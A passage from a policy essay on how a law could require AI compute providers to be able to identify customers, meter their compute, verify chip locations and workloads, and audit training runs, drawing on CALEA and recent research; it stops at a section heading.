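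The definition expired with the rest of the program on June 12, 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that court orders already in force allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027. In November 2026, Warner and Representative Jim Himes were pushing to renew the program before the new Congress arrived. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do so through the annual defense bill.

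Section 702 imposed a duty to assist, so a barber shop that fell under the 2024 definition could ignore it unless the government requested help. A capability mandate with the same wording would require the shop to start building oversight capabilities at once. The immediate costs might at least lead legislators to notice sooner that the definition was too broad.

"Access to equipment" is an especially poor test of which companies a compute mandate should cover. A landlord, an electrician and a cleaning contractor all have access to a server room, but none of them can tell what the servers are doing. Goitein points out that a business that can't pick out one target's messages might have to give the agency access to the equipment itself, and with it everyone else's communications. It makes more sense to cover the company that can separate one customer's use from another's.

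### Five ways to define coverage

A compute law could decide coverage by the type of service a company sells, the size of its clusters, the number of chips it runs, the amount of computing a customer uses, or the company's revenue. Most of these criteria have precedents.

A January 2021 executive order on foreign misuse of American cloud services took the first approach. It applied to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), defined broadly enough to include storage. That definition covers compute providers, but also a company that rents out one small server to host a website. The European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines cloud computing services, which rent out computers, separately from data center services, which house them. It also excludes most small companies.

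The revoked 2023 executive order based its reporting requirement on cluster size, covering any group of machines in one data center with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a peak capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. California legislators used the same two numbers in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, but dropped the condition that the machines be in one data center. With that condition, a company could have stayed exempt by linking two sites that were each just under the limit. The bill was partly a capability mandate because it would have required operators of such clusters to be able to shut down a customer's computing promptly.

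The 10²⁰ figure is high. It takes 100,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at 40 percent of its peak, that cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations, the 2023 order's threshold for reporting most models, in about 29 days. A cluster one-tenth the size would be exempt and could finish the same work in less than ten months. Drafters could instead start from the training run they want to catch:

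minimum cluster capacity = operations in the run ÷ (fraction of the peak achieved × longest likely run in seconds)

Completing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed requires a peak capacity of about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 29,000 of the same chips. A run of 10²⁵ operations requires about 2,900 chips. The law would also have to specify the numerical precision at which operations are counted, because one chip can perform several times as many operations per second on less precise numbers.

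Total peak capacity is a better measure than a chip count because chips get faster. A limit of 10,000 chips might be sensible this year but let through several times as much computing a few years later. A chip count is simpler, though, and an inspector can check it by walking through the building. A companywide count would include chips at many small sites, which customers would find hard to combine for one large run.

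The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Both laws regulate developers, who know what they have trained. The same test would be circular for a compute provider, which might need to meter its customers' computing to find out whether the law required it to have a meter. A threshold for customer compute works better as the level of use that a covered provider must be able to detect.

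California also uses revenue, reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers that earn more than $500 million a year. Revenue is a fair guide to what a company can afford but a weak guide to what its machines can do. A new cloud company can borrow enough to fill a data center with chips long before it earns $500 million. It would be more sensible to use revenue to decide which companies get extra time or financial help.

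The best option is probably to combine the cluster capacity and control tests, so that a company is covered if it operates a cluster above the minimum size and controls the systems that assign machines to users. The table compares how six kinds of company would fare under each of the five tests alone.

| Company | Service type | Cluster size | Chip count | Customer compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
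| Hyperscaler (a giant cloud company) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Specialist GPU cloud | Covered | Covered if large | Covered if large | Covered if a customer is large | May escape while new |
| Reseller | Covered | Escapes if it runs no machines | Escapes if it runs no machines | Covered if a customer is large | Depends on sales |
| Landlord that houses servers | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | May be covered |
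| Developer with its own data center | Escapes | Covered if large | Covered if large | Escapes, having no customer | Depends on sales |
| University cluster | Usually escapes | Usually escapes | Usually escapes | Usually escapes | Unclear |

### Hard cases

Any sensible definition would include hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but most of their business has nothing to do with AI training. The law could borrow CALEA's "insofar as" wording to cover a company's large AI clusters but not its email, office software or ordinary storage. Google also trains its own models, so a rule written only for rented clusters would miss the ones it uses itself.

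Specialist GPU clouds, such as CoreWeave, mainly rent out AI chips. The largest can host training runs as big as a hyperscaler's, and exempting them because they are smaller companies would lead customers to switch to them. The FCC similarly argued that criminals would move to unregulated networks. The capacity test would exclude a specialist with only a few hundred chips.

Resellers are more difficult. Suppose a reseller leases 20,000 chips from a large cloud and rents them to a startup. The cloud can measure the usage but may regard the reseller as its only customer. The reseller knows the startup but may have no access to the machines. The FCC's rule for cafés would cover the cloud and exempt the reseller. That exemption was tolerable for cafés, but here it would hide who is using the chips, which is what the government most wants to know. Internet telephony is a better comparison because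 the FCC covered both companies on the same call. The cloud should have to meter the computing, and the reseller should have to identify the customer, however few machines it owns. Large companies can also be intermediaries, as Microsoft was when it rented capacity from CoreWeave.

A landlord that only houses servers provides space, power, cooling and locks. It can see how much electricity a tenant uses, which is a clue to the cluster's size, but it can't see who is renting the chips or for how long. Making it build a meter would mean giving it access it doesn't now have to its tenants' machines. If regulators want to find clusters they don't know about, they could require landlords to report very large tenants, which is a much lighter duty. Some landlords also manage their tenants' servers, and one that assigned machines to users would meet the control test.

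Most university clusters would fall below any reasonable minimum. A campus with 500 of the chips described above would need almost 16 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A numerical threshold would spare universities a repeat of their argument with the FCC, and it would still cover a national research center that built an enormous cluster. Whether a university charges outside users shouldn't matter much, because payment doesn't change the size of a training run.

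An AI developer that owns its data center is the most important case. CALEA's main definition covers carriers "for hire," and the Act excludes private networks, so a compute law copied from it would probably miss a developer that trained only on its own machines. That would leave out some of the largest training runs and give developers that could afford it a reason to buy chips instead of renting them.

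Setting the threshold by cluster size solves the coverage problem, but developers that operate their own data centers would then be metering themselves. Their readings would be less useful than an independent provider's, but they would still give outside inspectors something to check. The law could require the same meter whether or not the developer operates the data center, and add outside verification where it does. Developers would reasonably object to reporting the same run under two laws, so one filing should satisfy both.

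The 2021 executive order applied to American companies and their foreign branches, but not to subsidiaries incorporated abroad, which are legally separate companies. If a capability mandate had the same limit, a provider could stop metering a customer by moving it from a data center in Virginia to a subsidiary's data center in another country. Congress could extend the duty to foreign companies that American ones own or control, as the United States does in its sanctions on Iran. The subsidiary might then face an American order to record customer information and a local law against handing it over. The mandate still wouldn't cover foreign providers with no American parent, so it would work best if the other countries with very large clusters adopted similar rules.

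## Capabilities for recording who uses AI compute and how much

Once a law has defined which companies it covers, it has to specify what they must be able to do. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers. As securers, providers protect their customers' models, code and data from theft and sabotage. As record keepers, they retain basic information about who their customers are and how much computing they use. As verifiers, they check facts about a customer, such as its identity or the kind of job it is running. As enforcers, they limit or cut off service to customers who break the rules.

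Providers already handle much of the security. Heim and colleagues think a careful customer of a security-conscious provider is safe from most opportunistic hackers, though almost certainly not from state-backed ones. They treat reporting to the government as separate from keeping records, so a provider could keep records for years and hand them over only in response to a lawful request.

Rental records resemble CALEA's call-identifying information because they show who used how many machines and when, but not what the machines computed. Most rental data would easily pass CALEA's "reasonably available" test.

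| Capability | What the provider must build | Data it produces | What providers already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYC check | A process for checking a customer's documents | Legal name, registration, address, directors | Names, payment details and IP addresses, some of which a customer can fake |
| Beneficial-ownership check | A way to trace the people behind a company | Names of owners and controllers | Probably little, though large customers have usually given this to their banks |
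| Chip-hour meter | A link between billing records and a verified customer | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Nearly everything |
| Estimate of operations | A standard calculation, with sensors for greater precision | Total operations and operations per second | Enough for a rough estimate |
| Cluster report | An inventory of large clusters | Location, capacity and network speed | Nearly everything |
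| Chip-location check | Software on the chips and a network of reference servers | The area each chip is in | Their own inventories, but rarely independent proof |

Heim and colleagues based their account of existing data on published privacy policies and interviews with large and small providers. These sources are good evidence that the records exist, but weaker evidence that different companies' records are compatible.

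### Checking identity and ownership

Egan and Heim (2023) set out the most detailed plan for identity checks, an idea they borrow from banking, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Before a customer passed a compute threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, a list of directors and a general description of the project. The provider would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, and check everything against government registries and sanctions lists. It would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs could include unexplained funding or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

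Egan and Heim's proposal is much narrower than the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to check every foreign customer of American cloud companies. It would start at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. Customers of that size usually negotiate with a sales team, so the provider already knows they are large, though it may not know who ultimately owns them.

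The difficult part is finding out who owns a customer. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal rule, due to start in January 2024, would help by making companies disclose their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the rule, so a provider would have to rely more on what customers told it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend software that searches corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies, though they concede that it can miss a sophisticated buyer when its data are old or incomplete. Their proposal is for chip exporters, who can't take a chip back after a bad sale, whereas a cloud provider that discovers its mistake can cut the customer off.

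Banking also shows that identity and reporting rules do little without enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. But customers began breaking up their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring.

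### From chip-hours to operations

Cloud providers generally bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip rented for one hour. A customer can give a false name, but Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible to falsify the hardware it rented or the hours it used. The meter a law would require is therefore mostly an accounting system that connects all of a customer's accounts, keeps a running total, and alerts someone when the total gets high. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached 100 percent without completing its identity check would lose access.

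To convert chip-hours into operations, a provider also needs to know what fraction of their peak speed the chips achieved. Heim and colleagues describe a theoretical estimate, which assumes a typical fraction, and an empirical one, which uses measurements such as readings from the chips' built-in performance counters, memory traffic, or power consumption. Some providers already collect these measurements to maintain their machines.

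Estimates of how much compute a customer used depend heavily on the assumed speed of the chips and the fraction of that speed they achieve. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent of peak speed. At the H100's usual rating of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, those chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10²⁶. If a law specifies only a number of operations, two honest providers could reach different answers about the same customer. The law also has to set the rated speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed to assume when nobody has measured it.

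Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of customers' compute use at cloud companies abroad that buy American chips. The provider would use its logs to calculate how many operations each customer ran, compare the result with the total hours billed, and report to the government or an accredited auditor twice a year. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium because a sophisticated customer could still evade it. The rating is a judgment, since nobody has yet used such audits to enforce export controls.

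### One run and four providers

Suppose a law requires a report on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a developer's chips perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak and achieve 40 percent of that.

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × fraction achieved × 3,600)

The run needs about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A single provider would see the customer pass the 50 percent warning after about two weeks.

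If the developer divides the work equally among four providers, each rents out 25,000 chips for the same 29 days, bills about 17 million chip-hours and records 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a quarter of the threshold, so no provider sees a run above it or gets even the first warning.

Heim and colleagues doubt that splitting a training run among providers to hide it would be practical on a large scale. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one, and few companies have enough chips. This argument is good for a run of 10²⁷ operations but much weaker for one slightly over 10²⁶, which a developer could split between two providers.

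They also recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total amount. In the example, each provider's 25,000 chips perform 10¹⁹ operations per second, enough to finish the whole run alone in 116 days. A provider could flag any customer with that much capacity, without knowing what the customer was doing with other providers. But the provider would also flag businesses that rent 25,000 chips for other reasons, and the flags wouldn't show that the four rentals were connected.

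Measuring a developer's total compute use across providers requires someone to pool the providers' records. At a minimum, each provider would submit the verified identity of the customer and its owners, the dates of use, the type of chip, and the number of operations performed, calculated by the same method at every provider. Ownership records are essential because a developer could open four accounts through four companies, and without those records the accounts' totals would not be added together.

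Pooling also has to be quick. With reports only twice a year, a 29-day run could have ended months before anyone added up the pieces. A total of 10²⁶ would still be only a lead, because the customer might have trained four unrelated models. An investigator would need further evidence, such as heavy data traffic between the sites, to tell whether the pieces belonged to a single run.

The pool must include every large customer, because nobody knows in advance which ones are splitting a run. Most of the customers who lose confidentiality will therefore have done nothing wrong. Anyone who sees a developer's chip-hours can estimate what it is spending and when its next model might be ready. Sharing this data with Google would be especially awkward, because Google rents chips to AI developers and also competes with them.

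Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. It would identify customers that providers share, but the basic version doesn't add up those customers' usage, so providers would need another protocol or a trusted party to do that. Competitors that share customer data also risk breaking antitrust law. Federal antitrust agencies have said that well-designed sharing of information on cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but Egan and Heim want official guidance for compute, or a statute if necessary.

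The simplest arrangement is probably for providers to report to a regulator or clearinghouse rather than to each other, and only on customers whose compute use reaches a set floor. With a floor of 10²⁵ operations, a developer splitting a run of 10²⁶ operations equally would need more than ten providers to keep every piece below the floor. Competitors would learn nothing directly, but the clearinghouse would hold many valuable trade secrets in one place.

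### Registering clusters and locating chips

Customer records are useful only if regulators know which data centers should be producing them. An operator filing a cluster report lists each large cluster's location, capacity and network speed, all of which it already knows. The revoked 2023 executive order required such reports. Avellar and Grunewald note that foreign data centers approved under one American export program must keep chip inventories and report twice a year. Heim and colleagues point to a European rule that requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed equipment to report their power capacity and data traffic. Regulators could use those figures to spot a site much larger than its owner admits.

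An operator might still omit a cluster or list chips it has sold. Chip-location checks could expose this. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. The reply includes a cryptographic signature that proves the chip's identity, which is a form of attestation.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. Several landmarks can narrow the area further. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion could have caused the delay.

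Published tests suggest this is accurate enough to identify a country in most cases. *GeoFINDR* (2025) located cloud-based virtual machines with an average error of about 23 kilometers, compared with 88 kilometers for one earlier method, though the experiment did not use AI chips. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applied speed-of-light limits to rented GPUs. Of the 169 reference points that responded, one gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong. The software could discard that error, but a network of reference points would need checking too.

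Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have also built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chips. They estimate that a full system would cost under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks.

Nvidia has since moved from a prototype to a product. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes optional software that locates chips by timing their communication with Nvidia's servers and is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia made location software compulsory for emerging cloud companies outside the United States. Nvidia's system, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

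This is a kind of private capability mandate, in which the manufacturer is demanding that its customers install a feature. Under CALEA, carriers could instead demand features from their manufacturers. The manufacturer's demand also weakens the argument that the checks proposed in the Chip Security Act are infeasible, although a system that works for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers.

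Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks as highly effective, meaning that even a state-backed buyer would find them difficult to evade. They also acknowledge that an adversary could manipulate the delays or take over a landmark, which is hard to reconcile with the rating. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is more cautious. Its September 2026 paper, *Tracking AI Chips*, concludes that the checks are affordable and would produce useful leads, but have significant shortcomings that policymakers have neglected. It recommends combining them with physical inspections and making one organization responsible for knowing where every chip should be.

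CSET's caution seems justified. The checks don't work while a chip is in a box or a warehouse, and a smuggled chip may never respond to them. The only evidence is then the missing response, which is informative only if a register lists the chip as one that should be running. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number that Fleet Intelligence covers.

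The chip's secret key is another weak point, because someone with physical access might extract it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by tiny differences in its hardware instead, and reports up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. Inspections can also fail. In a 2026 case described by Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro used non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers in place of servers already smuggled to China.

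Even a perfect location check doesn't identify the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote access through the cloud as an easy way around export controls. A restricted company can rent chips instead of smuggling them. Location checks are useful for keeping the cluster register accurate, but they can't replace KYC checks.

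### What a training threshold misses

Billing data give only an upper limit on the size of any training run, and the limit is often loose. A bill for 69 million chip-hours might be for one large training run, a hundred small ones, or a popular chatbot answering questions. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run, because researchers try many versions first. A customer whose total reached 10²⁶ operations might therefore have used only a quarter to half of that for the final run.

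A provider can ask what the computing is for and compare the answer with the customer's line of business. For example, Avellar and Grunewald suggest looking into a biology lab that uses an unusual amount of compute. They give this method their lowest rating for effectiveness because a front company can claim whatever business fits.

The threshold also becomes less meaningful over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below the threshold. Egan and Heim propose that the government review the threshold regularly, and they note that it might need to rise instead if society became better at managing the risks.

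Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what counts as training. In this method, a developer has a model attempt many problems, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to favor what worked. Much of the computing can go into the attempts, and these look like inference on a bill. If the law counts only the initial training, it misses a stage that can add a lot of ability. If it counts everything, it has to define when one run ends and the next begins, which is difficult for a model that its developer keeps improving.

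Inference compute matters as well as training compute. A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, without further training. Heim and colleagues add that the amount of inference compute indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. A customer could run a dangerous model on a huge scale without crossing a training threshold, particularly if someone else had trained it.

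One response is to count all of a customer's use over a fixed period, whatever its purpose. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a limit in GPU-hours per quarter, perhaps tied to the world's annual production of computing power so that it doesn't become too broad. Such a limit wouldn't depend on how developers build their models, and providers could apply it with the records they already have. It would also cover many companies that exceed it only because they have a lot of users. That is acceptable if the only consequence is an identity check, but exceeding the limit would be a poor reason to interrupt a customer's work.

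## Capabilities for checking what a workload is and stopping it

A chip-hour meter can show that a customer used 25,000 chips for a month, but not what the customer did with them. A regulator might want to know whether the customer was training a model, what software it ran, and whether the customer's account of the work is true. The regulator might also want the provider to be able to stop the job. The table ranks the tools for these tasks from most to least ready. "In service" means companies already use or sell the tool, "prototype" means researchers have built and tested it, and "proposal" means it has only been described in writing.

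| Capability | What it proves | What the inspector must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | The customer's jobs on that provider's machines have stopped | The provider | In service |
| Attesting a chip and its startup software | The chip is genuine and started with known software | The chipmaker and the chip's secret key | In service |
| Classifying work from the chip's own sensors | The activity looks like training | Whoever controls the machine | Prototype |
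| Classifying work from outside power sensors | The power draw looks like training, or unlike the declared work | The sensor and its installation | Prototype on one chip, simulation for a whole data center |
| Replaying samples of a training run | The developer did the work it declared | The computers that repeat the work | Prototype on small models |
| Recording all network traffic for later checks | The operator has not altered its records | A physical search for other connections | Proposal |
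| Chips that stop without a license | The chip can't run without permission | The chip's design and whoever issues licenses | Proposal |

### Telling training from other work

Inference only computes a model's predictions, while training also calculates and applies adjustments to the model's parameters. The extra arithmetic uses more energy, and applying the adjustments causes a brief dip in power. In a large cluster, the chips also pause to exchange results, so the cluster's total power draw rises and falls about once a second.

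Network traffic shows a similar rhythm during training, when a healthy machine either sends data at full speed or sends nothing. Heim and colleagues suggest looking for patterns like this, together with tens of thousands of linked chips, steady use and little traffic to the internet. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes switches that already record traffic microsecond by microsecond so that operators can find slow machines.

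In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested the idea on nine Nvidia GPU models. They ran 1,404 jobs, including training, inference, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, and read nine of the chips' built-in counters once a second. Their classifier separated training from everything else 98.2 percent of the time and misclassified other work as training in 3.06 percent of samples. Reading the counters doesn't measurably slow the job and reveals nothing about the customer's data or code. A more detailed profiling tool would have added at least 1,200 percent to the running time.

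The classifier did worse when the researchers disguised the training. It detected between 43 and 87 percent of training that used the hardest disguises, which it had not seen before. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several GPUs, which is encouraging because large runs use many chips. But the largest test used eight GPUs, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

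These results also depend on who reads the counters. A cloud provider usually controls the software beneath its customers, so it can read the counters directly. A developer with its own data center could report false readings, and the tamper-resistant hardware that would prevent this doesn't exist yet. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looked for signals that remain usable when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. Timing and memory delays can show that a chip is busy, but they are far from enough to identify the job.

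An inspector could instead use a sensor to identify a workload. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Disguising the training reduced its speed by 28 to 69 percent. However, someone has to attach and guard a probe at each monitored chip.

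A single meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate in each five-minute window. They used simulated power data because they had no measurements from a real data center. The meter also detects training only by a regular rhythm in power use, and some lawful inference has a similar rhythm.

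Another approach is to check whether the chips are doing what their operator declared. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss recording the physical signature of approved work and investigating anything that departs from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with a very small model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

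This method would work poorly for a cloud provider whose customers may run whatever they like, since every lawful new program would set off an alarm. It would suit a developer's own data center better, provided the developer declared everything it ran. An incomplete recording of the approved work can also make the monitor useless. In one of Kimpson's tests, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms.

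### What a 1 percent false-alarm rate means

Suppose providers run 10,000 lawful large jobs a year, and a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of them.

false alarms = lawful jobs × false-alarm rate = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

There will be about 100 false alarms whether there are zero or 50 real violations, but the share of alarms that point to real violations rises with the number of violations. This table assumes the classifier catches 96 percent of violations.

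| Real violations in a year | Violations caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | About 1 | 100 | About 1% |
| 10 | About 10 | 100 | About 9% |
| 100 | 96 | 100 | About 49% |

If violations are rare, nearly every alarm will concern a customer who has done nothing wrong. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a phone call, but if each inquiry takes an inspector two days, 100 false alarms would use up most of a working year. Stopping jobs automatically on the same evidence would be indefensible. Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a breach.

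A law also has to state whether the false-alarm rate applies to each job or to each time window. A rate of 1 percent per job would produce about one false alarm in every 100 lawful jobs, while 1 percent per five-minute window would produce about 86 in a single 30-day job, which contains 8,640 windows. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06 percent applies to 30-second samples, so a provider that treated every flagged sample as an alarm could expect about 88 false alarms a day from a single chip doing lawful inference.

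The remedy is to add up the evidence before raising an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues combined a day's windows into one decision, with a target of 0.1 percent false alarms per run. They got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. At the target rate, the 10,000 lawful jobs would produce about ten false alarms instead of 100. The method still caught 87 percent of runs within a day under the most effective disguise they tried. A real data center might be less tidy than the simulation, so the false alarm rate would need checking on site.

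### Attesting the software

Attestation can provide firmer evidence than power readings, but only about whether a machine started with approved software. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the machine starts, it calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each piece of startup software and signs the list of hashes with the key. An inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hashes with those of approved software. If anyone has changed the software, the hashes won't match.

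According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a customer can already confirm that a GPU is a genuine Nvidia Hopper chip running in confidential-computing mode, and a similar attestation report from the main processor covers the startup software. An inspector couldn't tell from these reports whether the machine is training a model. That would require the machine to run an approved measuring program and the attestation to cover that program too.

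Attestation could also show that a particular model produced a particular output. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google Cloud sells confidential virtual machines but doesn't offer attested execution to customers of Vertex AI, its service for running models such as Gemini. The paper estimates that companies could comply with a mandate for attested inference within two or three years by adapting what they have.

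The cost depends heavily on the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran three standard tests of AI models inside a protected environment on Amazon's cloud, so that an inspector could verify the results without seeing the model. The tests cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary inference on a GPU, mainly because the protected environment had no GPU. They cost only twice as much as the same work on an ordinary processor.

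All of this relies on the chip's defenses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND paper, notes that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Software updates can fix some flaws but not those in the silicon, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The paper is about rival governments, which would work much harder to break a chip than most cloud customers would, so imperfect attestation could still be useful for domestic regulation.

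### Replaying samples of a training run

A developer might declare that it trained one model on certain data for a certain number of steps. An inspector can test that by repeating small parts of the work. Researchers proposed the basic method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021, and in 2023 Yonadav Shavit made it part of a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. *SciCheck* (2026) has a recent version for smaller scientific projects:

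1. The developer divides the run into segments. At the start of each, it saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and the state of the training software, and it records which data the segment used.
2. It publishes a hash of the checkpoints, so it can't change them later without detection.
3. Only then does a random draw select the segments to check, so the developer can't prepare just those.
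4. The inspector loads a selected checkpoint, repeats the segment on the same data, and measures how far the result is from the developer's.

The number of samples needed depends on how much of the record is false.

chance of finding a false segment = 1 − (1 − false share)^(number of samples)

If a tenth of the segments are false, an inspector who samples 29 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one in a thousand is false, the inspector needs about 3,200 samples for a 96 percent chance. *ReplayAudit* (2026) calculates that an inspector would have to check 180 of 200 segments to have a 90 percent chance of finding a single false one. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a developer that invented much of its declared work, but poor at finding one small change to the training data.

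Checkpoints also take up storage. ReplayAudit gives the example of a 200-step job that adapted an existing model. Saving a checkpoint every 10 steps took about 0.77 gigabytes, and the inspector had to repeat 5.5 steps on average to check a single step. Saving every 100 steps cut the storage to about 0.11 gigabytes but raised the average to 50.5 steps. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the parameters alone take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, so saving checkpoints often would be expensive.

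Replaying an honestly reported computation may not reproduce its results exactly. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which varies between types of chip. *OVIG* (2026) therefore accepts small differences, within a boundary set by experiment. It describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimized training systems, and cryptographic proofs of a whole training run as still requiring too much computation for routine use on large models.

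Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) nevertheless achieved exact replay in *OPEN-1B* by forcing every chip to do its arithmetic in the same order. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s for about four weeks, using roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations. The 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order is about 26,000 times higher. Gensyn released a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and anyone can repeat a step on one ordinary machine and get an identical result. Fixing the order of arithmetic made training about five times as expensive, which no developer would willingly accept for a frontier model, although Gensyn expects to reduce the overhead.

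The inspector needs computers it trusts and access to the developer's code and data, which are valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a small, jointly guarded cluster, where the inspector controls the machines and the developer controls what information leaves.

Replay can't reveal a second run that the developer never declared. An inspector could look for one by comparing the data center's energy use with the energy the declared work needed, but the energy an operation uses varies with the numerical format and the data.

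maximum hidden operations = (energy that declared work might explain − energy it really used) ÷ energy per hidden operation

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these ranges on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity, a figure that can exceed 100 percent because hidden work might use a faster, less precise format. When the inspector could also repeat the declared work, and under the tightest restrictions considered, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. On a cluster that can perform 10²⁷ operations, 5.9 percent is still enough for a run well above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

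### Recording network traffic for later checks

Network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, could supply evidence that doesn't come from the chips. Baker and colleagues propose logging a random sample of the traffic between servers and comparing it with the declared work. Tapping every link between chips would require redesigning the hardware around the chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps where a data center connects to the outside world. A device there hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the data. Months later, the inspector can pick some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which reruns the work to check whether it gives the same output. The operator can monitor the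 line to the inspector to confirm that it carries only hashes.

The scheme's main attraction is that both sides don't have to trust the same processor. However, someone must make sure that no other cable or transmitter connects the building to the outside. The scheme wouldn't stop a hidden training run, but it would make it hard to get the finished model out. Nobody has built the device yet, though there is a detailed specification. The designers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

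Their design is mainly for data centers that serve chatbots, so the stored data would include users' conversations, and the operator would have to keep all of it for as long as the rules required. CALEA required carriers to isolate one subscriber's calls and protect everyone else's. A legislature committed to this principle would find the scheme hard to accept for ordinary cloud services. The scheme makes more sense for a treaty between governments that have few other ways of checking on each other.

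### Slowing or stopping a job

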